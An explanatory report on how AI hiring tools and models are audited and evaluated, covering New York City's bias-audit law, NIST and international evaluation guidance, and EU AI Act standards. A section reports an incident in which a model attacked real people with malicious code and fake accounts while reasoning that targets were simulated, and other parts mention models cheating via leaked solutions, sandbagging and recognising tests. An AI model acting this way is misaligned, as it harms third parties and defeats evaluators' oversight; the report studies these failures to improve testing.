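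The city's rules allow the misleading pooled audit. An audit may use historical data from one or more employers that use the tool. Employers A and B could both rely on the pooled audit if each gave the auditor its own data, and an employer that has never used the tool could rely on it without contributing any. Wright and colleagues read the rule as requiring each employer to publish its own report, but the department's text expressly lets several employers rely on the same audit. The department's résumé example is itself a pooled audit, using data the vendor collected from multiple employers, so the reassuring 0.98 for women could conceal the same pattern.

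The summary must explain the source of the data, so a reader would probably learn that the auditor had pooled it, but not the rates at A and B, because the rule does not require them. The required calculations are a minimum, and a careful auditor could add separate figures for each employer, or for each type of job, since the same reversal can happen inside one company that hires both engineers and shop assistants. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law also lets an auditor leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if the summary discloses the omission, and the rules largely leave it to auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

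### What the city asks of auditors

The rule defines an independent auditor as a person or group capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything the audit covers. It disqualifies anyone who has helped use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a financial interest in either. The employer still chooses and hires the auditor.

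The rule does not require auditors to have any qualification, training, experience or accreditation. The department keeps no list of approved auditors, because the law does not require its approval. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection, recommended in its comments on the draft rule that the department "establish standards for auditors", but the final rule contains none. Some later state laws address this gap by regulating the auditors themselves. Under the New York City rule, someone with no training in statistics could audit employers A and B, calculate every figure correctly, meet every requirement and report that the tool favours women.

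### What students found when they looked for the audits

Wright and colleagues studied whether employers were publishing audits and whether job seekers could find them. They drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, most of which had recently hired Cornell University graduates. They then trained 155 Cornell students to search as an applicant would, on company websites, LinkedIn and Indeed, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students searched in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The researchers checked the students' submissions, then emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything, and found two more reports.

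Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

These figures are strong evidence that job seekers rarely came across the information the law was meant to give them, but they don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer without a report may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover it, or may be hiding a bad result, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

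The results that employers published were favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. There is reason to suspect that employers withheld bad results, though the tools may have been fair. In interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, hiring tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

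The law gives employers a motive to withhold unfavorable results. The researchers estimate that the maximum fine for ignoring the law is $547,500 a year, while a published low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. That legal risk has changed since 2023 but has not disappeared. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group whatever the employer intended. In December 2025 New York State wrote disparate impact expressly into its own human rights law. Selective posting also undercuts the claim that a fixed metric makes tools comparable, because readers can compare only the results employers chose to post.

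Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give the score. They also propose that employers send their audits, in a common format, to one public collection. Employers could report results for human recruiters too, since an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 for the software can't tell whether recruiters would do better or worse.

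### How well the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's phone line for questions and complaints. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Their firm, DCI, sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

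The Comptroller's staff then repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. They found at least 17 potential violations where the department had found one problem. The potential violations involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The number of actual violations is unknown because the department declined to commit to fully investigating the potential ones. Even so, two official reviews of the same companies should not differ this much, so at least one of them was unreliable.

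Lack of skill is part of the explanation. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department acknowledged having limited technical expertise. The department had an arrangement to get help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but the Comptroller found that it had not consulted that office when deciding on potential violations and had not followed its own enforcement workbook. The city had thus written a standard for the calculation without making sure that either auditors or officials were competent to judge the result.

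The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. The lack of evidence means little, because most test complaints were misdirected and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to consult the technology office, review bias audits more thoroughly, check that employers renew them each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why so few people complain or to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, although the Comptroller had found that the law allows such a process.

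### What the city has changed since

The city has since added money and staff. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. In September he announced a Research and Analytics Division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). The mayor also plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450. That autumn three city agencies issued a policy statement warning companies about harmful uses of algorithms, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026).

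The audit itself has not changed. In November 2026 WilmerHale still described the employer's duties as having an audit done within the past year, publishing the results and notifying candidates. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but does not amend Local Law 144. The new division could give the department the expertise to notice a pooled audit like the one for employers A and B. It will help less with employers that have decided the law does not cover them, because they publish nothing for it to review.

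## American and international guidance on how to run a model evaluation

New York City required one calculation and left almost everything around it to the auditor. Recent guidance on testing AI models instead advises evaluators on each decision they make, from the first question to the final report, and usually asks them to record the choice and the reason for it. It contains no compulsory formula or pass mark.

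The main American text is AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, from the centre at NIST that tests advanced AI models. NIST released the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are preliminary and voluntary. NIST appears not to have issued a final version.

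The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* for outside evaluators, published in July 2026, builds on the American draft and adds detail, especially on capability elicitation. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) explains that the Network's first list of agreed practices already reflected much of the American centre's work. The similarity between the two documents is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Both cover automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers.

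### Choosing what to test

Suppose a developer states that its new model lacks the specialist chemistry knowledge to help someone make a toxic substance, and a government department hires an outside evaluator to check. Under the Network's guidance, the evaluator first establishes why the department wants the test, because the purpose shapes every later choice. To test the developer's claim, the evaluator has to look for the model's best performance. If the department were instead choosing which of two models to buy, the evaluator would need questions on which the models perform differently.

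Next the evaluator defines the measurement construct, which is the concept the test should capture. "Chemistry knowledge" is too vague, but a usable definition might be the ability to answer graduate-level questions about reaction conditions and purification without internet access. The Network also asks evaluators to state what the definition excludes, such as helping a user rescue a failed experiment, and to measure the construct's components separately. If half the questions include diagrams, a model that reads diagrams badly will score poorly even if it knows the chemistry. The definition also limits what the evaluator can claim, since answers to exam questions can't support a statement about laboratory skill.

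New outside evaluators will mostly use tests that other people built, so much of the advice is about choosing them. The evaluator surveys the public benchmarks, writes down what each is supposed to measure and, where possible, reads the questions. A benchmark may directly test what the evaluator wants to measure. If it tests something related instead, as a general chemistry exam would, the evaluator needs experts, real use cases or a threat model (an account of who might cause harm and how) to support the link. If every leading model scores 98%, the benchmark is "saturated" and can't separate them. A score of 10% could be poor or impressive if nobody knows how human chemists would do.

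A public benchmark may also have been in a model's training data, which is a reason to keep questions private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a benchmark with private questions. Scale AI built it with NIST's centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models on it. They were generally right about half the time, and the best scored around 67%.

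Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain from using a model. A score on 600 questions is related to that gain but doesn't measure it, because it reflects only the models' answers, not what a novice achieved with them. Under the guidance, an evaluator who used DualChem to estimate that gain would have to argue that the score is linked to it.

### Running the test

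The evaluation protocol is the full set of procedures, including how the questions are worded, how many tries the model gets and how its answers are scored. The Network takes three design principles for protocols from AI 800-2: comparability, external validity and cost control. Comparability is the hardest to apply. Evaluators should always score different models' answers by the same criteria, but they need not use the same prompt, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another and lead evaluators to underestimate it.

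In capability elicitation, the evaluator deals with this problem by rewriting the instructions, changing the format or raising the reasoning effort (how much a model reasons before it answers) and seeing how the score changes. When a developer claims that a model lacks certain knowledge, weak elicitation is the dangerous mistake, because it can make a false claim look true. But an evaluator who tries fifty rewrites on the same questions will probably find wording that happens to suit them, and the score will overstate what the model knows.

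Evaluators can address this problem by dividing the questions. With a 200-question benchmark, they might use 3 questions to explore how the model responds, use 147 to tune the prompts and settings, and reserve 50 for the final test, without looking at them during tuning. The Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but treats these shares as a rule of thumb because the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

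Some settings can change a result without anyone noticing. Two companies that host the same model may run it differently, such as in a compressed form that performs worse, so evaluators should record which provider they used. Answers can vary from run to run even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. The most important setting for the chemistry test is whether the model's safeguards are on, because a model that refuses every question scores zero whether or not it knows the answers. Since the developer's claim is about what the model knows, the evaluator should ask for a version with the safeguards off and state in the report that they were off.

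A simple rule can mark multiple-choice answers. For open-ended ones, evaluators often use a language model as a judge and give it a rubric, which sets out what an answer must contain to earn each mark. The guidance recommends having human experts mark a representative sample and comparing their marks with the judge's. It also suggests prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses the human marks to correct the judge's total. If the judge passes 70% of all answers, and on the shared sample it passes 6 percentage points more than the experts do, the corrected estimate is 64%, with a margin of error that allows for uncertainty in the correction. These methods don't help if the test already measures something other than what evaluators intended. The Network warns that the decision to automate can cause this by pulling evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score.

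Evaluators should start with small runs, keep complete records of the model's answers and the judge's marks, and read them, particularly where a run failed or looks odd. They may find that the model misread an instruction, quietly refused, or found the solutions in a file left in the test environment. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by more than half once reviewers excluded shortcuts of this kind.

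The guidance also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps, which can reveal a badly hosted model. In the chemistry case, this check will miss the evaluator's poor elicitation if the developer also elicited its model poorly, because both scores will be low, with no large gap between them.

### What a margin of error covers

Suppose the evaluator asks each of the 50 final questions 10 times. The model answers 30 of them correctly every time and never answers the other 20 correctly. Its score is 300 out of 500, or 60%, and the margin of error depends on what that score is meant to describe.

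NIST's AI 800-3 supplies the distinction. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. Two kinds of variation matter. Answers to the same question can differ from one try to the next (call this W), and the chance of a right answer can differ from one question to another (call this B). With *n* questions and *k* tries at each, the usual 95% margins are approximately:

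margin for these questions alone = 1.96 × √(W ÷ nk)

margin for the wider class = 1.96 × √(B ÷ n + W ÷ nk)

The chemistry model never changes its answers, so W is 0. Each question has a success rate of either 100% or 0%, so B is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If the department cares only about these 50 questions, the margin is 0 points, because another round would give 60% again. If the questions stand for graduate chemistry in general, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.24 ÷ 50), or about 14 points.

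A common error is to treat the 500 answers as 500 independent pieces of evidence, which gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.24 ÷ 500), or about 4 points. That figure is wrong for both purposes. Repeating the same questions 100 times each would shrink it to about 1.4 points, although the test would cover no more chemistry. A true margin of 4 points would require about 500 different questions. Dividing the benchmark also widens the margin. Testing on all 200 questions would have given a margin of about 7 points, and testing on only the 50 held back doubles it.

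With the wider margin, the plausible range runs from 46% to 74%. If practising chemists score 65% on the same material, the department can't rule out that the model knows as much as they do, and it certainly can't conclude that the model lacks specialist knowledge. A second model that always got 32 of the 50 right would undoubtedly be better on this benchmark, but a two-question lead is too small to show that it knows more chemistry.

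Keller and colleagues applied their approach to 22 leading models on three benchmarks. They favour generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, this method gave similar scores to plain averaging and narrower margins of error for the wider class of questions, but it relies on more assumptions. The difficulty estimates can also expose problems in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how difficult the questions were for the models.

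The wider margin assumes that the 50 questions resemble a random draw from the class, but benchmark writers rarely pick questions that way. The AI 800-2 draft also cautions that the analysis may not account for variation in prompt format.

### Models that succeed only some of the time

An average can leave out as much information as a margin can. This example compares the chemistry model (model A) with a made-up model B that has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly on any try.

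| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 30 questions always right, 20 never | Each question right 6 times in 10 |
| Average score | 60% | 60% |
| Questions with at least one right answer in 10 tries | 60% | Nearly 100% |
| Questions with 10 right answers in 10 tries | 60% | Under 1% |
| Margin, these questions alone | 0 points | About 4 points |
| Margin, wider class | About 14 points | About 4 points |

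Which row matters depends on the claim. Someone seeking dangerous information who can recognise a correct answer needs to get it only once, so model B is the greater worry. A pharmacist who relies on each answer would find B useless, but could learn which topics to avoid with A. The Network therefore asks evaluators to combine repeated tries in a way that suits the purpose, and to report the method they chose. NIST's researchers found the same pattern in real data. Models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. They were more consistent on any single table question than on any single logic question, but their success varied more between table questions.

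Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft should give such differences much more weight. It uses "reliability" for a property of the AI system, whereas psychologists use the word for a property of a test. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness to changes such as a reworded request, predictability (whether the system can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad its failures are). The draft treats the number of tries per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the comment calls for repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

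Their evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but their overall measure of reliability improved only marginally. They call these findings preliminary, and the models are now at least a generation old, so the size of the gap today is uncertain. The example of models A and B shows why reliability should be measured separately whatever the size of that gap.

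The comment also reports that the researchers found errors in the answer key of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. When an agent confidently solved a task, a wrong key made it look overconfident. After the researchers removed the faulty tasks, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. An evaluator who uses more refined measures therefore has to check the answer key more carefully than one who reports only an average.

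### What the Network's document leaves out

The Network chose automated evaluations because new outside evaluators are likely to run them first. Its exclusions matter a lot for safety claims, as the example of the chemistry model shows.

| Left out | What it would show about the chemistry model |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Whether a determined user can get past its safeguards |
| Agent evaluations | Whether it can carry out a long task with tools |
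| Propensity evaluations | How likely it is to behave harmfully when it could |
| Human uplift studies | Whether people achieve more with it than with, say, an internet search |
| Expert capability assessment | Whether it can do specialised tasks at a professional level |
| Interpretation of results | Whether the score supports the developer's claim |

For several of these, the Network points to work by others, such as METR's protocol for agents. Some gaps are closing. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says the Network's members will turn next to common problems in evaluation, with particular attention to agents. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about uplift.

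The gap in the last row would matter most to an assessor. A document can explain how to arrive at 60% without explaining what the department should do about it. AI 800-2 goes somewhat further, with a part on analysis and reporting that advises evaluators to share details and qualify their claims, but neither text would establish whether 60% is safe.

### When a model recognises the test

The guidance assumes that a model's behaviour in a test indicates how it will behave elsewhere. The Network acknowledges that cues in the input can change a model's behaviour, and calls this a challenge to external validity. Evaluators should report any remark by the model that it is in a test and discuss the remark's effect. They can't conclude that a model is unaware because it makes no such remark, and measuring unspoken awareness is still an open research problem.

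In July 2026 AISI found that models in its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people unconnected to the tests. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody was harmed. That October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) and a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined the model's conduct.

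The researchers rebuilt the situation as a simulation. They gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, they also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person outside the evaluation, and the rate of attacks did not fall. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In its written reasoning, it frequently concluded that the targets were part of a simulation, for reasons that did not support that conclusion. It never gave a faulty argument that a target was real. Other developers' models showed similar results.

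Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They advise against discounting the attacks on the grounds that a model which believes nobody is real has shown nothing about how it would treat real people. Their findings support this advice, because if the belief had caused the attacks, good evidence against it should have reduced them. In the original incident, the belief was also false, and it did not protect the maintainer.

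The evidence is limited because all the replays concerned cybersecurity and were simulations, so a model could have noticed real cues that they were simulated. AISI also cautions that a model's written reasoning alone can't establish why it acted as it did.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better in the replays, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. In separate AISI tests that gave models the chance to continue an act of sabotage, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI urged caution about these results, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations.

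Counting remarks such as "this is probably a simulation" is therefore not enough. The evaluator has to examine the evidence behind each remark and test whether behaviour changes when that evidence is removed, which takes further experiments and more judgement than an automated scan can supply. In this incident, AISI set out to measure a capability but learned about an agent's propensity, and the Network's document excludes both agents and propensities. Even so, the document's advice to isolate test environments carefully and disable internet access where the task doesn't need it would have helped, though the stated reason for that advice is to stop cheating.

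### Blind tests and shared reporting formats

Some of the remaining problems, such as contamination, call for institutions because a single evaluator can't solve them. On 24 July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data their developers have never seen. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), outside organisations supply an unpublished dataset and a task that uses it, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with results from one model and three tests, on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and video events. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks.

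Blind data protects against memorised answers and gives every model the same conditions. However, it means outsiders cannot follow the Network's recommendation to read the questions and judge whether they measure what the benchmark's name suggests. Readers of an AITE score have to trust NIST and the organisation that supplied the data to make that judgement. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* reports that the programme has few tasks so far, and cautions against expecting a model to perform similarly on new ones. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor score can choose not to take part.

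*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models.

Reporting is the other shared problem, because good practice is of little use to readers who can't see whether the evaluator followed it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) designed a common record for test results and applied it to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. (It is separate from the XAI Evaluation Card, which covers metrics for explanations.) Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a prompt or sampling setting. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported on the same metric, their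 scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

Most earlier formats ask evaluators to fill in a form. Reuel and colleagues argue that people have rarely adopted such forms, so their software collects the information from existing sources and marks what is missing. It also traces each score to the exact subset and scoring rule behind it. For example, a reported 99.4% for GPT-5 on "MATH" refers to the MATH-500 version. The researchers describe the cards as a permissive standard, in which a partly completed record is still useful. That should help adoption, but a company can still leave awkward fields blank, with no penalty except that readers may notice.

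In the chemistry case, publishing the questions would contaminate the benchmark and might help the people the department is worried about. A Canadian AI Safety Institute paper that accompanied the Network's document favours being as open as possible but disclosing such material selectively. An assessor would then need private access to the withheld part.

### Whether it is too early for standards

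Some evaluators doubt that the science is ready for standards. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the tested settings. Reuel told the same programme that testing a whole system, or several agents together, adds more sources of variation, and called the situation "a mess". If that is right, a published method may gain authority it hasn't earned. Once buyers ask for it by name and firms build software and train staff around it, changing it becomes expensive, even after researchers find a flaw. For example, New York City still requires the same impact ratio calculation as when enforcement began, despite its known weaknesses.

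This guidance is usually defended as voluntary and open to revision. In its draft, NIST describes the science of AI measurement as developing rapidly and promises updates. NIST began work on a broader standard for testing AI with an outline for a "zero draft", a preliminary text that is open to public comment over several rounds and is meant to work alongside ISO/IEC standards. NIST is also trying to avoid prescribing a single method. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the TEVV-Athlon, released in draft in August 2026, a four-stage procedure that organisations use to design their own assessments.

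This reply is strongest for rules about disclosure. A requirement to report the prompt, the number of tries and the state of the safeguards will still make sense after evaluators find better prompts. The arithmetic that separates 4 points from 14 won't go out of date either. Advice on how to tune a prompt or when to trust a language model as a judge is much less suited to a fixed rule, because it depends on how today's models behave.

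The guidance's voluntary status also offers less protection than it seems to, because a law or contract can make it mandatory. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to show several of the same kinds of validity. Revision also takes time. AI 800-2 has been a draft for ten months, and the Network is only now turning to agents, which developers already sell. So far the guidance looks more likely to lag behind the models than to commit evaluators to a bad method.

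Waiting to set a standard also does harm, because evaluators keep using weak methods in the meantime. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark papers gave uncertainty estimates, and those papers date from a period without agreed guidance. A modest standard that made everyone state a margin of error and what it covers would be an improvement, even if its advice on elicitation soon needed replacing. Flexible frameworks such as the TEVV-Athlon avoid committing to one method, but if every organisation designs its own assessment, results become harder to compare and readers have to judge a new design each time.

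## The European Union's rules on evaluations and outside evaluators

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, attaches legal duties to evaluations, although researchers still debate whether the science is ready for standards. "High-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, must meet general requirements, which technical standards are meant to turn into procedures. The most capable general-purpose models come under separate rules, and their developers can follow a code of practice on how to test a model and when to bring in outside evaluators. Both sets of duties were due to start before the standards, or the people to apply them, were ready. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules but let those for general-purpose models start on time.

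### From a legal requirement to a standard

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set broad requirements for providers, the companies that develop or sell high-risk systems. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company that sells a hiring tool in Europe has to examine its data for bias, but the Act, unlike New York City's rules, doesn't prescribe a calculation.

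Harmonised standards are supposed to spell out the Act's requirements in detail. The European Commission requests them from CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, whose joint committee on AI is called JTC 21. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if the standard reflects the law accurately, submits it for listing in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Once it is listed, authorities presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method but must then prove that it is good enough, so most companies will probably run the tests the committee chose.

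Testing for bias also requires data that European privacy law protects closely, such as people's ethnicity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets providers use such data for bias testing only when strictly necessary and when synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate. Providers must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

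### Who carries out the assessment

A conformity assessment is the check that a system meets the requirements before it goes on sale. For hiring tools, credit scoring and most other listed high-risk uses, the provider does the check itself. Unlike New York City, the EU does not require an outside assessor for hiring tools, but it sets detailed qualifications for the assessors it requires in other cases.

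National authorities designate the outside assessors, called notified bodies, which are involved in two kinds of case. A provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, needs a notified body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them, called common specifications. For AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, whether one is needed depends on the law covering that product. Some product laws let manufacturers assess themselves if they follow standards, but a manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can do so only if it has also followed standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the system. In both cases, a company may have to find an outside assessor because a standard is missing.

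Under the European Union's amending regulation, a notified body's designation will specify what it is competent to assess. One set of codes covers types of product, another biometric systems, and a third technologies, including image processing, text processing and generative AI. A body with the codes for medical devices and image processing could assess software that looks for tumours in scans, but would need a different technology code to assess a medical chatbot. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, is responsible for some assessments, such as those of biometric systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but it must entrust the work to notified bodies, which the company pays directly.

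### Why the standards are late

The only harmonised standard in place, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning a provider's internal procedures for developing and maintaining its systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. The standard gives companies a clearer way to show that they meet Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates in claiming that "This standard changes everything." A hiring company could have excellent procedures and documents and still run a bias test that misses the bias.

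Two drafts come closer to the risks themselves.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Applicable since October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, with publication listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, with publication listed for March 2027 |

The publication dates come from the entries for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* and *AI Risk Management* (2026) in a standards catalogue as it stood in June 2026. Comments on the risk management draft were still arriving this autumn. *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, gives 11 November as the end of Germany's consultation.

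The original deadline was April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* that the two bodies then missed a deadline in autumn 2025 and aimed for the end of 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the bodies' limited resources and the need for consensus in one of Europe's largest and most diverse standards committees. He adds that parts of the Act have no counterpart in existing international standards, so the committee could not simply adopt those. Commission officials linked the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025),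 so the shortage of competent people affected the writing of the standards as well as their use.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the key AI standards. A draft normally goes through an enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties comment, and then a formal vote. For these standards, the two bodies decided to skip the vote if the enquiry's result was positive, and asked for small groups of experts already active in the committee to finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that the enquiry stays open to everyone and that the measure is exceptional and temporary. But when the vote is skipped, the committee deals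 with comments from the enquiry only in the standard's next version. If a commenter finds that a test measures the wrong thing, companies may still have to use it, with a legal presumption in its favour, until the revision appears.

### How the dates moved

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay (Euronews, 2025). CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the proposal contained "backstop" dates, the latest the rules could start. The final regulation replaced these with fixed dates, 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates. The delay also covers the duty to make high-risk systems transparent, which would apply to the European lender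 mentioned earlier.

EN 18286 took legal effect about three months after it was adopted. If the risk management standard appears in March 2027 and takes as long, hiring companies will have about five months to apply it under the new dates.

The rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. For example, a vendor that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the unchanged tool to private employers without ever doing a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

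### What the Code of Practice asks of an evaluation

The Act's other route covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable or widely used that they could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The Code is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways. Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code does not create a presumption that a company following it has met the law.

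Before releasing a model, signatories must carry out evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour". The Code divides rigour into three qualities.

Internal validity means that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free of methodological flaws. Evidence for it includes a large enough sample, checks that the test questions weren't in the training data, and close reading of the model's outputs. In the earlier chemistry test, an evaluator who treated 500 answers to 50 questions as 500 independent results would not meet this standard.

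External validity is the extent to which results hold outside the test. The evaluator can support it by documenting how the test differs from real conditions, for example that the test is an exam while the real work happens in a laboratory.

Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that others can check them. A company can show it by having outsiders replicate the results or by securely giving the AI Office the test materials. Reproducibility is narrower than reliability, because a score that changes when someone rewords the questions could still be reproducible.

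The Code does not name construct validity, and its nearest requirement is that methods be "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk". An assessor who doubts that exam questions measure a model's ability to help build a weapon would have to argue from that general phrase. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the research institute RAND, offers practices for achieving all three qualities but calls its list preliminary.

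The rules on capability elicitation are more specific. Evaluators must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and must reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. They must also use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond current best practice. This requirement rises as methods improve, which partly addresses the worry that a standard will lock in a bad method. But no agreed list of state-of-the-art methods exists, so each company initially decides whether its own tests qualify.

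Companies also set their own pass marks. Each company defines measurable tiers of risk, explains why they are suitable, and adds a safety margin for uncertainties such as weak elicitation. It then reports to the AI Office how it ran and scored each test, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The public gets at most a summary of this report. If a model cheated in one run out of ten, five random samples would include a case of cheating only about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples, but an official would first need a reason to suspect a problem.

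### When a company needs outside evaluators

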